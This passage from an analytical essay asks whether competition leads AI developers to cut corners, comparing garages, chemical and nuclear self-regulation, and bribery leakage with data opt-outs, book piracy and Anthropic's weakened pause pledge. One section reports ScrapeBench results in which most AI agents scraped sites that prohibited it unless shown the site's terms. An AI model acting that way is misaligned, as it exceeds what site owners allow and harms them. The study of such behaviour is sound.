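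Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised a car's chance of passing by 0.089 percentage points, after controlling for the car's make, model, age and mileage and for the neighbourhood. About 7 percent of cars failed, so each additional competitor led to a pass for roughly one in every 80 cars that would otherwise have failed. The first competitor had about three times the average effect. This is relevant to AI because only a few companies compete at the frontier.

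A higher pass rate does not prove cheating, so Bennett and colleagues looked at garages that test only their own fleets, such as police cars or a utility's vans. These garages have no customers to lose, so the effect should disappear there if cheating was the cause. Their pass rates did not rise with the number of garages nearby.

The researchers also compared older and newer cars, because the rules made one form of cheating harder on the newer ones. A mechanic can hide a fault by erasing the car's stored error codes just before the test, but some of the car's internal monitors will then show that their checks are unfinished. The rules allowed two unfinished monitors on cars from 1996 to 2000 and only one on later models. Each additional rival raised pass rates by 0.25 percentage points on the older cars and had almost no effect on the newer ones. Part of that gap could arise because newer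 cars fail less often anyway, but it suggests that competition does much less damage when cheating is difficult.

This is mainly evidence of adaptation, since garages with more rivals nearby applied a lower standard. Garages also lost customers after failing their cars, and that pressure could lead to selection against strict garages, but Bennett and colleagues did not test whether strict garages were more likely to close. Their estimates only partly support their description of new garages as leading a "race to the bottom". New garages responded about four times as strongly as established ones to each additional competitor, but they started out stricter. By these estimates, they became more lenient than established garages only with five or more competitors nearby, and most garages had far fewer.

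The effect was also modest. Bennett and colleagues estimate that without nearby competitors, there would have been at least 39,000 more failed tests over the four years, an increase of about 2 percent. They caution that garages choose where to open, so the relationship may not be entirely causal.

An AI developer is like one of these garages when a customer wants something the rules forbid and a rival will provide it. An outside evaluator that a developer chooses and pays is even more like them, because a strict evaluator could lose its next contract just as a strict garage loses repair work. Unlike the garages, AI developers can usually change their prices, which Dewatripont and Tirole's model suggests would weaken the effect of competition on conduct.

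The car industry offers a comparison with fewer and larger firms. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research that linked fiercer competition to more cheating on emissions standards. The researchers measured competition by a carmaker's market share and by how many similar models a buyer could choose instead. They used data on actual emissions because laboratory results were unreliable. Volkswagen had installed devices that could detect when a car was being tested and change how it ran.

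### A code of conduct without penalties

American chemical companies tried to stop firms from cutting corners by agreeing on their own standards after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. In 1989 their trade association created Responsible Care, a set of principles and codes covering more than 100 management practices, and required every member to adopt it. The codes required certain procedures but didn't set targets for cutting pollution. Companies graded their own progress, and no outsider had to check it. The association had never expelled a member for falling short, and one of its board members said the approach had no force behind it.

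King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members of the programme cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. American law requires factories to report toxic releases, which gave King and Lenox data on 3,606 factories belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each factory's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business. Of these firms, 130 belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 by 1996.

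Members improved no faster than non-members, and in the main analysis they improved more slowly. After 1990, non-members cut their emissions about 11 percentage points a year faster than they had before, while members sped up by about 2 points. The industry nearly halved its toxicity-weighted emissions over the decade, so a member could truthfully report large cuts while improving more slowly than companies that had made no commitment.

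It is safer to conclude that the programme produced no visible benefit for its members' emissions than that joining made companies worse. When King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant, though this is a weak test because it depends on the few firms that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than others and so looked dirtier than they were.

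Companies that polluted more than others of their size and type were more likely to join. King and Lenox suggest that membership worked as a kind of insurance, because it made good and bad performers harder to tell apart. Yet they found no sign that cleaner companies were leaving to avoid being associated with polluters. These findings concern which companies chose to be members. The study did not examine whether polluters took business from cleaner competitors, which would be selection by the market. If members made less effort to cut pollution because membership protected them, that would be adaptation, but weak scrutiny would be as much a cause as pressure from rivals.

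The voluntary safety commitments that AI companies gave the White House in 2023 resemble Responsible Care in that a breach carried no fine. AI companies also share a reputation, as chemical companies did after Bhopal. Lenox (2004) points out in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails, which tempts each firm to leave the effort to others. Outsiders may find such shirking harder to detect in AI than in chemicals, where King and Lenox had ten years of legally required emissions reports. They note that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries.

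By 2002, the industry had replaced the programme's old codes with a new management system and added a security programme that outsiders had to verify, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report that credits his and Lenox's research with a direct role in improving Responsible Care.

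### A voluntary scheme that worked

Nuclear power is a more encouraging case. American operators also regulate themselves through an industry body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. King and Lenox cite a detailed study by Joseph Rees, who judged the institute highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents.

Unlike the chemical association, the institute had a government regulator behind it. It twice passed its assessment of a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could then carry out its own inspection, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. Rees called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". An operator that ignored its peers risked losing its income from the plant, a far larger penalty than embarrassment at a meeting of chief executives.

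Nuclear operators also had less reason to cut corners, because there were fewer of them than chemical companies and government regulation limited competition between them. Rees studied only one industry in depth, so we cannot tell from his account how much of the effect came from the regulator and how much from weak competition. AI also has few leading companies, but they compete more intensely. A similar arrangement might work for AI if the regulator made the difference, but it might not if operators behaved well because they were not competing for customers.

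King writes that effective industry programmes rely on a threat from government or campaigning organisations, and often use third parties to check compliance. Nash observes that environmental codes at American trade associations have emerged in industries that the public and government distrust or consider inherently unsafe. These industries already have strong reasons to improve, so it is hard to tell how much of any later improvement the codes produced.

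### When bribery moves to other firms

Even a rule with legal force may not cover every competitor. The OECD Anti-Bribery Convention commits its member countries to punish companies that bribe foreign officials, but it does not bind companies from other countries, which may be competing for the same permits and contracts.

Jensen and Malesky (2017), in *Nonstate Actors and Compliance with International Agreements*, studied foreign companies operating in Vietnam. After the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention entered its enforcement stage in 2010, bribery fell sharply among companies from member countries and rose about as sharply among companies from other countries. This is called leakage, which occurs when a forbidden activity moves from those bound by a rule to those who are not.

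The comparison has an advantage over the Responsible Care study, where companies chose whether to join, because a company in Vietnam could not easily change its home country when enforcement began. But other things may have changed around 2010 for companies from countries outside the convention, including the kinds of business that invested. The result also does not show whether total bribery rose or fell, because that depends on how many companies were in each group and how much they paid.

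*"Leakage" in International Regulatory Regimes* (Chapman, Jensen and colleagues, 2021) uses a formal model to explain the pattern. In the model, the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention can reduce bribery by companies from member countries and increase it among the rest. According to the Duke Center for International Development's *Did OECD Anti-Bribery Convention Increase Bribery*, enforcement makes bribery more expensive for the companies it covers, so they win fewer of the opportunities that bribes can buy. Those opportunities become available to other companies, which then have more reason to pay bribes.

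A company that refuses to bribe can lose the business to a rival, as Alder can when it refuses a sale. The Vietnamese evidence is therefore more relevant to restrictions on selling chips or access to models than to rules about training data. It shows only that bribery moved, not whether the companies that bribed then took market share from those that stopped, which would be selection.

The Duke Center does not regard the convention as a failure, but it recommends that such agreements include as many relevant parties as possible and enforce the rules more firmly on signatories. Wide membership alone may not be enough. Picci, Crippa and Malesky argue in *Unpacking Compliance and "Leakages" in International Regimes* that uneven compliance among parties can also encourage leakage. A country that signed an agreement on AI but seldom enforced it could attract the same business as one that had never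 signed.

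## Does taking data without permission pay?

Copying a website against its owner's wishes costs Birch almost nothing and, unlike a bribe, doesn't take a sale away from Alder. The copying pays off if the extra text makes Birch's models noticeably better and Birch doesn't have to pay too much for it later.

### How much the missing text is worth

Fan and colleagues found no compliance gap in average scores on general knowledge, but this result applies only to one kind of test, one model size and one amount of training. They measured the gap in two ways. The exact method trains two models from scratch, one with the forbidden text and one without. The other method, which takes less computing, starts with a model already trained on permitted text and gives it a final phase of training with or without the forbidden text.

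Fan and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of educational web pages. They counted a site as opted out if its robots.txt file disallowed any crawler on a list of AI crawlers in January 2025. The filtered model's lead of 0.3 points comes entirely from one of the ten tests, Winogrande, where it scored 57.5 and the unfiltered model scored 52.2. On the other nine, the unfiltered model averaged 41.4 and the filtered one 41.1.

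Neither difference is much evidence of what the models have missed, because both were mostly guessing. Each Winogrande question has two possible answers, so guessing scores 50 percent. On a five-option test of common sense, where guessing scores 20 percent, both models scored between 20 and 21 percent.

The cheaper method showed a gap in medicine. After training a model on 1.6 trillion permitted tokens, Fan and colleagues trained it on 100 billion more, with or without medical sites that had opted out. Including those sites raised its score on questions about biomedical research from 61.4 to 63.0, and on a set of health and science claims from 44.5 to 46.9. The same experiment on a model first trained on only 90 billion tokens showed no clear benefit. The gap may therefore appear only when a model has learned enough to use the extra material, in which case small experiments would understate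 how much performance a frontier developer loses by excluding those sites. Fan and colleagues do not settle how the gap changes with model size.

They also removed 1,158 news publishers altogether, including those that had not opted out. The average fell only slightly, from 42.8 to 42.6, and the model did no worse on questions about politics or changing facts. One reason is that other sites republish the news. Pages sharing a long passage with the *New York Times* made up 0.35 percent of the unfiltered collection and 0.27 percent of the filtered one. Alder can respect the newspaper's refusal and still train on copies of its articles from other sites.

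Following opt-outs did make the model worse at resisting false statements written to deceive it. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) suggests a possible cause. It found that 60.0 percent of reputable news sites banned at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1 percent of misinformation sites. A developer that obeys these bans therefore loses a larger share of reputable news than of misinformation.

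These results also depend on when the data was collected. According to *terms.txt* (2026), which proposes a new file for stating terms to AI systems, bans on AI crawlers were almost unknown in April 2023. A year later they covered more than 5 percent of the text in large training collections, and more than a quarter of the text from the most actively maintained sites. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that 13.4 percent of the 100,000 most popular websites and 25.2 percent of the top thousand blocked GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler for training data. A developer that crawled before these bans could lawfully hold text that an equally scrupulous newcomer must do without.

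### Models trained only on open text

A developer that respects opt-outs can still use everything whose owner has not objected. In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) followed a much stricter rule, using only text that is in the public domain or carries a licence allowing anyone to use, change and share it. They gathered eight terabytes from 30 sources, including government documents, research papers, old books and computer code.

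To test the quality of openly licensed text, researchers trained otherwise identical models, each on 28 billion tokens from a different collection. The model trained on openly licensed text did best on tests of scientific and scholarly knowledge. It did significantly worse than models trained on unlicensed web text on several tests of common sense, perhaps because openly licensed collections contain few personal blogs or pages about hobbies and sport.

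Kandpal and colleagues then trained a model with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. It beat models of the same size and training budget that were trained on unlicensed text on more than half of the tests, and by a wide margin on code. But the rival models dated from 2023 and 2024, and developers have since become better at cleaning and mixing data, so some of the new model's advantage may come from better preparation rather than from the text itself.

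The larger problem is the quantity of text. To reach 2 trillion tokens, Kandpal and colleagues had to repeat some sources up to 16 times. Qwen3 8B, a Chinese model of similar size trained on 36 trillion tokens, did much better than their model on most tests. Less strict developers can also use as much text written by other AI models as they like. Kandpal and colleagues left this text out because it is legally unsettled whether anyone can put an open licence on the output of a model trained on unlicensed text.

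Apertus, the Swiss model whose developers removed opted-out sites from older collections, gives a rough idea of what happens at a larger scale. It has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. Before any training as an assistant, it scored about as well on general language tests as Meta's Llama 3.1 model of the same size, and slightly worse than Alibaba's Qwen2.5. These projects had different budgets and staff, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the data, but Apertus does show that honouring opt-outs left enough text to build a respectable large model in 2025. Nobody has run the controlled experiment on a model at the commercial frontier.

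### Which crawlers obey

AI companies run at least two kinds of program that read the web. Training crawlers gather pages in bulk, while fetchers retrieve a page when a user asks a question. Most recent measurements are of fetchers, so they provide little evidence about how companies obtain training data.

The evidence on training crawlers is relatively favourable to the large companies. *Is Misinformation More Open?* cites one earlier study that found major AI crawlers generally respected robots.txt and another that found moderate compliance. Some apparent violations came from programs pretending to be a well-known crawler.

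Cui, Zha and colleagues, in *The Odyssey of robots.txt Governance*, looked for violations by prompting models to recall sentences from sites that banned their developers' crawlers. Of 1,796 sentences, Gemini 1.0 Pro closely reproduced 112, Claude 3 Haiku 95 and GPT-4o-mini 65. This is weak evidence that the developers ignored the bans, because the prompts for these models included words from the target sentence. Every sentence also predated 10 May 2023, and OpenAI did not announce GPTBot until that August, so the developers could have collected the pages before the sites banned their crawlers. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could also have bought the text from a data supplier.

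A developer that wants forbidden text may not need to ignore robots.txt, because it can download someone else's copy. Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation, publishes large copies of the web. Its crawler has its own name, so a site can block an AI developer's crawler and still admit Common Crawl's. Cui and colleagues found 5,880 cases in which a site's instructions to the two kinds of crawler conflicted. Among 98 sites whose written terms prohibited AI training, only 43 completely blocked GPTBot, and 18 let in every AI crawler. Birch can therefore end up with text from a publisher that has refused it, even though its own crawler follows robots.txt.

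Fetchers are less likely to comply with robots.txt. In March 2025, Cui and colleagues set up a website, used robots.txt to bar OpenAI's fetcher from one folder, and asked ChatGPT to summarise a page inside it. The fetcher read robots.txt and retrieved the forbidden page within the same second. OpenAI's documentation said at the time that site owners could opt out.

By late 2026 OpenAI's position had changed. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI's documentation as saying that "robots.txt rules may not apply" because a person starts each request. In the paper's tests that autumn, neither OpenAI's fetcher nor xAI's ever requested robots.txt. xAI's also identified itself as an ordinary browser and sent requests from more than a thousand networks, so a site owner would struggle to block it. Anthropic's fetcher had checked robots.txt within the previous hour for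 99.9 percent of its page requests.

The test sites admitted every crawler, so Chen and colleagues could not observe whether Anthropic's fetcher would have obeyed a ban. The experiment on ChatGPT shows that a program can read the file and then ignore it. OpenAI relaxed its standard between the two studies, but neither study contains evidence that it did so because of its rivals.

TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI firms, has published the most quoted violation rates. Its *State of the AI Bots* (2025) found that 13.26 percent of AI requests bypassed robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, up from an earlier 3.3 percent. Digiday reports that TollBit's figure for the fourth quarter was 30 percent. PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds* gives a rate of about 15 percent on European sites for the first half of 2026, but this is a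 share of page-fetching agents, not of all requests, so it does not show that behaviour improved. The rise in TollBit's 2025 figures is believable, but they need independent confirmation because the company earns more when publishers worry about unpaid copying.

Users can also send an AI agent to copy pages for them. *ScrapeBench* (Imperial, Slate and Kolt, 2026) tested six models on requests to scrape the home pages of 1,626 websites that prohibited it. When the prompt didn't mention rules, Grok obeyed the prohibition 11 percent of the time and the other five models almost never did. Human volunteers obeyed it about as rarely. On 1,024 of the sites, the prohibition appeared only in the terms of service, which few people read. When the prompt included the text of the site's terms and robots.txt, GPT, Claude and Gemini each obeyed more than 70 percent of the time.

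Site owners have responded by blocking crawlers rather than asking them to stay away. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025) found in *Somesite I Used To Crawl* that blocking tools run by network companies gave stronger protection than robots.txt, but few sites used them. Robots.txt itself carries no penalty for crawlers that ignore it. Developers that took data without permission have faced their largest costs in copyright cases over books.

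### What the courts penalised

Anthropic downloaded at least seven million book files in 2021 and 2022 from two pirate collections, Library Genesis (LibGen) and the Pirate Library Mirror. Three authors sued in 2024. Frankfurt Kurnit's *What You Need to Know About the Anthropic AI Copyright Settlement* summarises what followed. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup held that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use but refused to excuse the piracy. He then allowed the authors to represent all the affected rights holders, and a trial was due in December. Anthropic settled in September for $1.5 billion.

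Anthropic later bought millions of printed books, many second-hand, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. Alsup held that this was also fair use, although no author had agreed to it. Anthropic was liable for pirating books but owed nothing for training on books without permission.

Two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta, which had also used pirate libraries, because the thirteen authors suing it had not shown that its models harmed the market for their books. He warned that copying books to train AI without permission will often be illegal, and he left open a separate claim that Meta had shared pirated files with others while downloading them.

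The start-up ROSS Intelligence lost in court after using a competitor's material without permission to build a legal search tool. It had asked for a licence from Thomson Reuters, which owns the rival service Westlaw. Thomson Reuters refused to help a competitor, and ROSS then obtained training material based on Westlaw's case summaries through a contractor. The Rio Times reports in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) that the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in September 2026 that this was not fair use. The court distinguished the search tool from generative AI, so the decision does not settle whether a chatbot's developer may do the same.

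Neither Anthropic nor Meta had to give up a model, although American regulators have ordered companies to delete models in other kinds of cases. Anthropic must destroy the pirated files and every copy made from them. Ropes & Gray's *Anthropic's Landmark Copyright Settlement* (2025) says it must do so within 30 days of final judgment, or later if other lawsuits require it to preserve the files. Anthropic certified that it had not used these files in any commercial model, according to *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025) by Lieff Cabraser, a law firm for the plaintiffs. Meta won its case, so it kept its models. The ROSS appeal concerned liability and did not decide what the company would have to pay or delete. ROSS had closed in 2021 and blamed the cost of the lawsuit.

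Anthropic may still have to pay more. The settlement covers only past acts and gives the company no licence for future training, and authors can still sue over anything its models produce. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that 100 authors and publishers left the settlement and filed their own lawsuits, and that several appeals followed final approval in July 2026.

### Was it a good bet?

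Fortune, in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (2026), reports that Anthropic's revenue for that quarter was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. The same $1.5 billion looks very different depending on the comparison:

| Compared with | Amount | The settlement is equal to |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2025 | $1.4 billion | 99 days of revenue |
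| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion | 8 days of revenue |
| Lowest statutory damages | $362 million | 4 times this amount |
| Highest statutory damages | $72.4 billion | 2% of this amount |

The last two rows multiply the 482,460 books in the settlement by $750, the usual legal minimum per infringed work, and by $150,000, the maximum for deliberate infringement. Anthropic is paying in instalments until September 2027, which lightens the burden for a company growing this quickly.

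Under the deterrence condition, taking the books did not pay if the chance of being caught times the penalty exceeded the gain. The penalty is now fairly clear, but the gain, which could have been time, is hard to estimate. If the pirated books had put Anthropic's business nine days ahead, the company would by the third quarter of 2026 have collected about nine extra days of revenue at that quarter's rate, which is more than the settlement. But most revenue goes to costs, and Anthropic made an operating loss that quarter. If its certification about commercial models is accurate, the books may also have brought its products to market only slightly sooner.

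If buying and scanning a second-hand book costs $20, seven million books would have cost Anthropic $140 million, less than a tenth of the settlement, so it would have saved money by buying them from the beginning. But in mid-2021 it had announced only $124 million of investment in total, so piracy gave it a library that it probably could not have afforded. At that time, no court had yet ruled that scanning purchased books for AI training was fair use.

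The settlement also did not pay for most of the files Anthropic took. It excluded duplicates and books whose owners had not registered their copyright in time, so it paid for 482,460 works out of at least seven million files. That comes to around $3,100 per work paid for, but about $214 per file taken.

The bet looked much riskier in September 2025 than the eight days of revenue suggest. Alsup had already rejected the company's main defence on piracy, and a jury could have awarded up to $72.4 billion, about 13 years of revenue at the rate Anthropic was earning that quarter. Even a 5 percent chance of that award would have meant an expected loss of $3.6 billion, more than twice what Anthropic agreed to pay. A trial was also risky for the authors. CADE's *US judge approves Anthropic’s $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors* reports that the court rejected complaints about the size of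 the payment partly because the complainants had overlooked the dangers of a trial.

Nobody could have counted on revenue growing twelvefold in the following year. Looking back also draws attention to the companies that survived. The cost of defending itself was enough to shut ROSS down before any court decided whether its copying was legal.

The largest possible award probably mattered less to Anthropic when it downloaded the books. A start-up cannot lose more than it owns, so in 2021 a penalty of $72 billion was hardly a stronger deterrent than one of $500 million. Large penalties deter established companies far more, but Anthropic already had the files by the time it became one.

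### Asking first, and paying

According to Chhabria's opinion, Meta first tried to buy licences, and its head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million on them. Meta contacted publishers, but some showed little interest and others did not own the rights, which belonged to individual authors. In spring 2023, after learning that LibGen had pirated copies of most of the books Meta might license, the company gave up on licensing and used those copies.

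Internal messages unsealed in the case add two reasons. One employee argued that licensing even a single book would weaken the company's plan to rely on fair use. According to an email, LibGen was essential for matching the best models, and OpenAI and the French developer Mistral were, by word of mouth, using it too. The email also says that approval came after the question had gone up to "MZ", evidently Mark Zuckerberg.

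This is unusually direct evidence of adaptation, because Meta's staff cited rivals' supposed conduct while deciding whether to break a rule. But the claim about OpenAI and Mistral was hearsay, and Meta might have acted on it whether or not it was true. Meta might also have stopped seeking licences just because rights were scattered, negotiations were slow and a free alternative existed. The record does not show how much each reason mattered.

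The worry about fair use was reasonable, because courts disagree about it. Judges deciding whether copying is fair consider the harm to the market for the original work. If developers commonly pay for training data, authors can argue that unpaid copying deprives them of those fees. Alsup and Chhabria both rejected this argument, but the trial judge in the ROSS case accepted in 2025 that harm to a possible market for training data counted. Where courts take that view, a developer that pays for licences helps create evidence against those that don't, and possibly against itself if it has also copied without paying.

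Anthropic made less effort to get licences. According to Alsup, the executive it hired in 2024 to obtain books sent an email or two to large publishers and then let the conversations lapse. Alsup said the executive might have reached an agreement if he had continued, since another technology company soon reached one with a major publisher.

In November 2024, HarperCollins asked some of its authors to let a technology company, which Bloomberg identified as Microsoft, train AI on their books for three years. The price was $5,000 a book, split equally between author and publisher. At that price, licences for the 482,460 books in Anthropic's settlement would have cost $2.4 billion, which is $0.9 billion more than it cost to take the books and settle.

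The comparison is rough. HarperCollins was offering selected non-fiction, and a buyer of half a million books could probably have negotiated a discount. Microsoft also got the right to keep training on the books for the length of the deal, which Anthropic did not. But under Alsup's ruling, anyone can now buy a used copy and scan it, which is far cheaper than what either company paid. Unless higher courts disagree, that ruling makes it harder to sell licences for books that are already in print.

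A licence is worth more when it gives access to material that a developer can't buy second-hand, such as today's news or a private archive. *Web Crawler Restrictions* found websites, mostly news outlets, that blocked the popular AI crawlers except for one whose owner had a licensing agreement with them. If Alder pays for such an agreement, it gains an advantage over every rival that respects the ban, but much less of one over Birch, which reads the site anyway. A licence therefore becomes less valuable to the developer that pays for it as more developers ignore such bans.

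No study has isolated what licences did for the companies that bought them, partly because the biggest buyers also copied without paying. In 2024 OpenAI agreed to a deal with News Corp worth more than $250 million over five years, according to the *Wall Street Journal*, which News Corp owns. OpenAI was also defending lawsuits from other publishers and authors. *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2026), by Authors Alliance, describes the combined cases as still pending in November 2026. OpenAI's commercial success is therefore weak evidence of whether paying was worthwhile.

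Adobe is a clearer example of a developer that avoided taking data without permission. It trained the first version of its image generator, Firefly, on pictures from its own stock library, openly licensed work and images whose copyright had expired. Adobe made this a selling point, advertising Firefly as safe for commercial use and offering business customers protection against copyright claims. But Bloomberg reported in 2024 that about 5 percent of the training images came from AI generators, including Midjourney, whose developer had trained on pictures from the web without asking their owners.

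## Do developers that test longer or hold back lose ground?

Anthropic finished training the first version of Claude in the summer of 2022 but did not release it. Time's profile *Inside Anthropic, the AI Company Betting That Safety Can Be a Winning Strategy* (2024) reports that the company wanted to run more safety tests and feared setting off a race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic did not release Claude to the public until March 2023. By September 2026 OpenAI had 1.2 billion weekly users, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap*.

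Anthropic may have lost the consumer market by delaying Claude's release. But nobody knows whether Claude would have caught on as ChatGPT did, and Anthropic later grew very fast. It made the decision to wait privately, so it could have changed its mind without breaking a promise. A year later, it promised publicly to stop if its safeguards fell behind.

### The pledge of 2023

Anthropic (2023) adopted version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September of that year. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels. Level 2 covered Claude 2 and similar models of the time. Level 3 covered models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and operate without help. Each level had its own safeguards for storing and releasing models. Under the policy, Anthropic would pause training, delay release, or both if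 it became able to build models faster than it could put those safeguards in place.

The company planned to test its models each time their "effective compute" (computing power, adjusted for better training methods) grew fourfold, and at least every three months. It designed the tests to give a warning with a sixfold margin of effective compute left before the danger, so a model that narrowly passed one test could grow fourfold before the next and still be within the margin. If a test gave a warning and the next level's safeguards were not ready, the company would stop training.

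Anthropic also planned for the commercial damage of a pause by promising to manage its finances so that it could afford one. Customers would keep the models they already had. In a footnote, the company said it would measure the danger of its models against a world without other firms' language models, so a rival's dangerous model would not make its own acceptable. The one exception was an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

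Anthropic wrote in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a document for the British government, that it was adopting these rules "unilaterally" and that the commitment to pause was perhaps their most notable aspect.

### How the exception grew

When Anthropic rewrote the policy in October 2024, it doubled the interval between full assessments to six months, explaining that the old schedule had made teams test often instead of well. It also widened the exception. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the company could now lower its safeguards if any rival had passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

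OpenAI added a similar clause to its safety policy six months later. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to "adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", which presumably means more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause. The clause is narrower than Anthropic's in one way, because it applies only after a rival has released a high-risk system. But OpenAI itself decides whether it has met the conditions.

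Then, on 24 February 2026, Anthropic published version 3.0 and dropped the pledge. The company now separates what it will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and most of the demanding safeguards for future models are recommendations.

| Policy | When rivals' conduct could justify a lower standard | What the company would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | A reckless actor is about to cause a global catastrophe | Consult governments and explain itself publicly as far as possible |
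| Anthropic, October 2024 | A rival passes or nears a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk and lobby for regulation |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Verify the change in risk, announce the adjustment and keep the stronger safeguards |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | No trigger needed, because the stricter standards are only recommendations | Publish its reasoning, including a comparison with rivals if it relies on one |

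Williams and Freund describe the last step as a change of starting point. Anthropic used to start from a high standard that it might lower if rivals did not match it. Now it starts from a lower standard and will raise it if rivals raise theirs too or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic did not weaken the safeguards already in place.

### The reasons Anthropic gave

The central argument comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which says that the danger from AI depends on what every developer does. If one company paused development to improve its safeguards while others carried on with weak ones, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence events. The world could end up less safe as a result.

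That is a claim about selection, but Anthropic changed its policy before it had seen any selection happen. In the version that took effect in July 2026, the company still admits that this situation "has not yet arisen", although it considers it likely enough to prepare for. The change was therefore an adaptation to what rivals might do. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had put the Level 3 safeguards in place on its own "at reasonable costs", but it was worried about the higher levels. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

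The argument also has to show that losing the lead makes the world less safe. In Gan's model, a developer that slows down alone does badly, but the probability of catastrophe still falls from 75 to 57 percent. All developers in the model put the same share of their computing power into safety, however, while Anthropic is imagining rivals with weaker protections. If those rivals are careless enough, or if the careful company's research protects everyone, slowing down alone could instead raise the probability of catastrophe. Anthropic may be right that its presence at the frontier makes the world safer, but it has an obvious interest in believing so, and any of its competitors could make the same argument.

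Competition was one of several reasons. Anthropic had expected its tests to show clearly when a model became dangerous, but they did not. By early 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge. The company could therefore no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that it was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the trials finished. Anthropic had also hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments to act, but the US government was becoming less inclined to do so.

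Williams and Freund describe another problem, which a company would have had even without rivals. If declaring that a model had crossed a threshold meant enormous expense or a pause, the company had a reason not to declare it. Jared Kaplan emphasized rivals more when he spoke to Time. Futurism quotes him as saying Anthropic felt that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for the company to stop training. According to Semafor, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

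The promise might have held Anthropic back later that year. One threshold in its current policy is an observed or expected doubling in the rate of AI progress that is plausibly due to AI doing the research. In an amended share prospectus of 10 November 2026, the company said it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Williams and Freund write that the old policy used much the same measure for its highest research threshold. On reaching that threshold, the company would have had to have stronger safeguards ready or pause. The current policy recommends that developers at this point be able to resist theft by well-resourced attackers, including those backed by leading states, but Anthropic commits itself only to a list of security projects, internal monitoring, alignment tests and published reports. It is impossible to know whether the old policy would have stopped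 Anthropic, since the 2024 exception might have applied.

### The people who had relied on it

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him on more than a dozen occasions that the company's Responsible Scaling Policy bound them "to a mast". They said this when he asked about an earlier promise not to push forward the frontier of AI capabilities, which he believed Anthropic had broken. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects several such complaints. Another is about Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had scolded a sceptic for doubting that the policy set out when the company would pause. Hubinger has since said he meant only that the conditions were clear, not that they could never change.

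Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic benefited because people believed it would stop if things became dangerous. That belief partly shaped their decisions about whether to work for the company, support it or stop criticising it. The policy had always allowed for revisions, so Anthropic broke no rule of its own by changing it, but a company that lets people rely on a promise owes them more than its written terms require.

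Few of these critics wanted Anthropic to keep the promise. Habryka thinks the old policy was "obviously unworkable" and should never have been published. He thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it but should still be held accountable for breaking its promise. Mowshowitz also thinks it is better for a company to admit that it will not keep a promise than to break it quietly on the day of a release. Williams and Freund, who had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, came to view the new policy more favourably, partly because its risk reports cover models that the company uses only internally. They still worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments but not the reports.

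Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, wrote that the company had misjudged how policy and coordination would develop, and that it was looking for the firm commitments that would have the most effect in an environment "less promising than we'd expected". Habryka replied that a commitment is not firm if the company is still experimenting with it.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms in the same position may race or hold back depending on what each expects of the other. A public promise is one of the few ways to change those expectations, but after a well-known promise fails, the loss of trust makes new ones less effective.

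### Cheap promises and shorter tests

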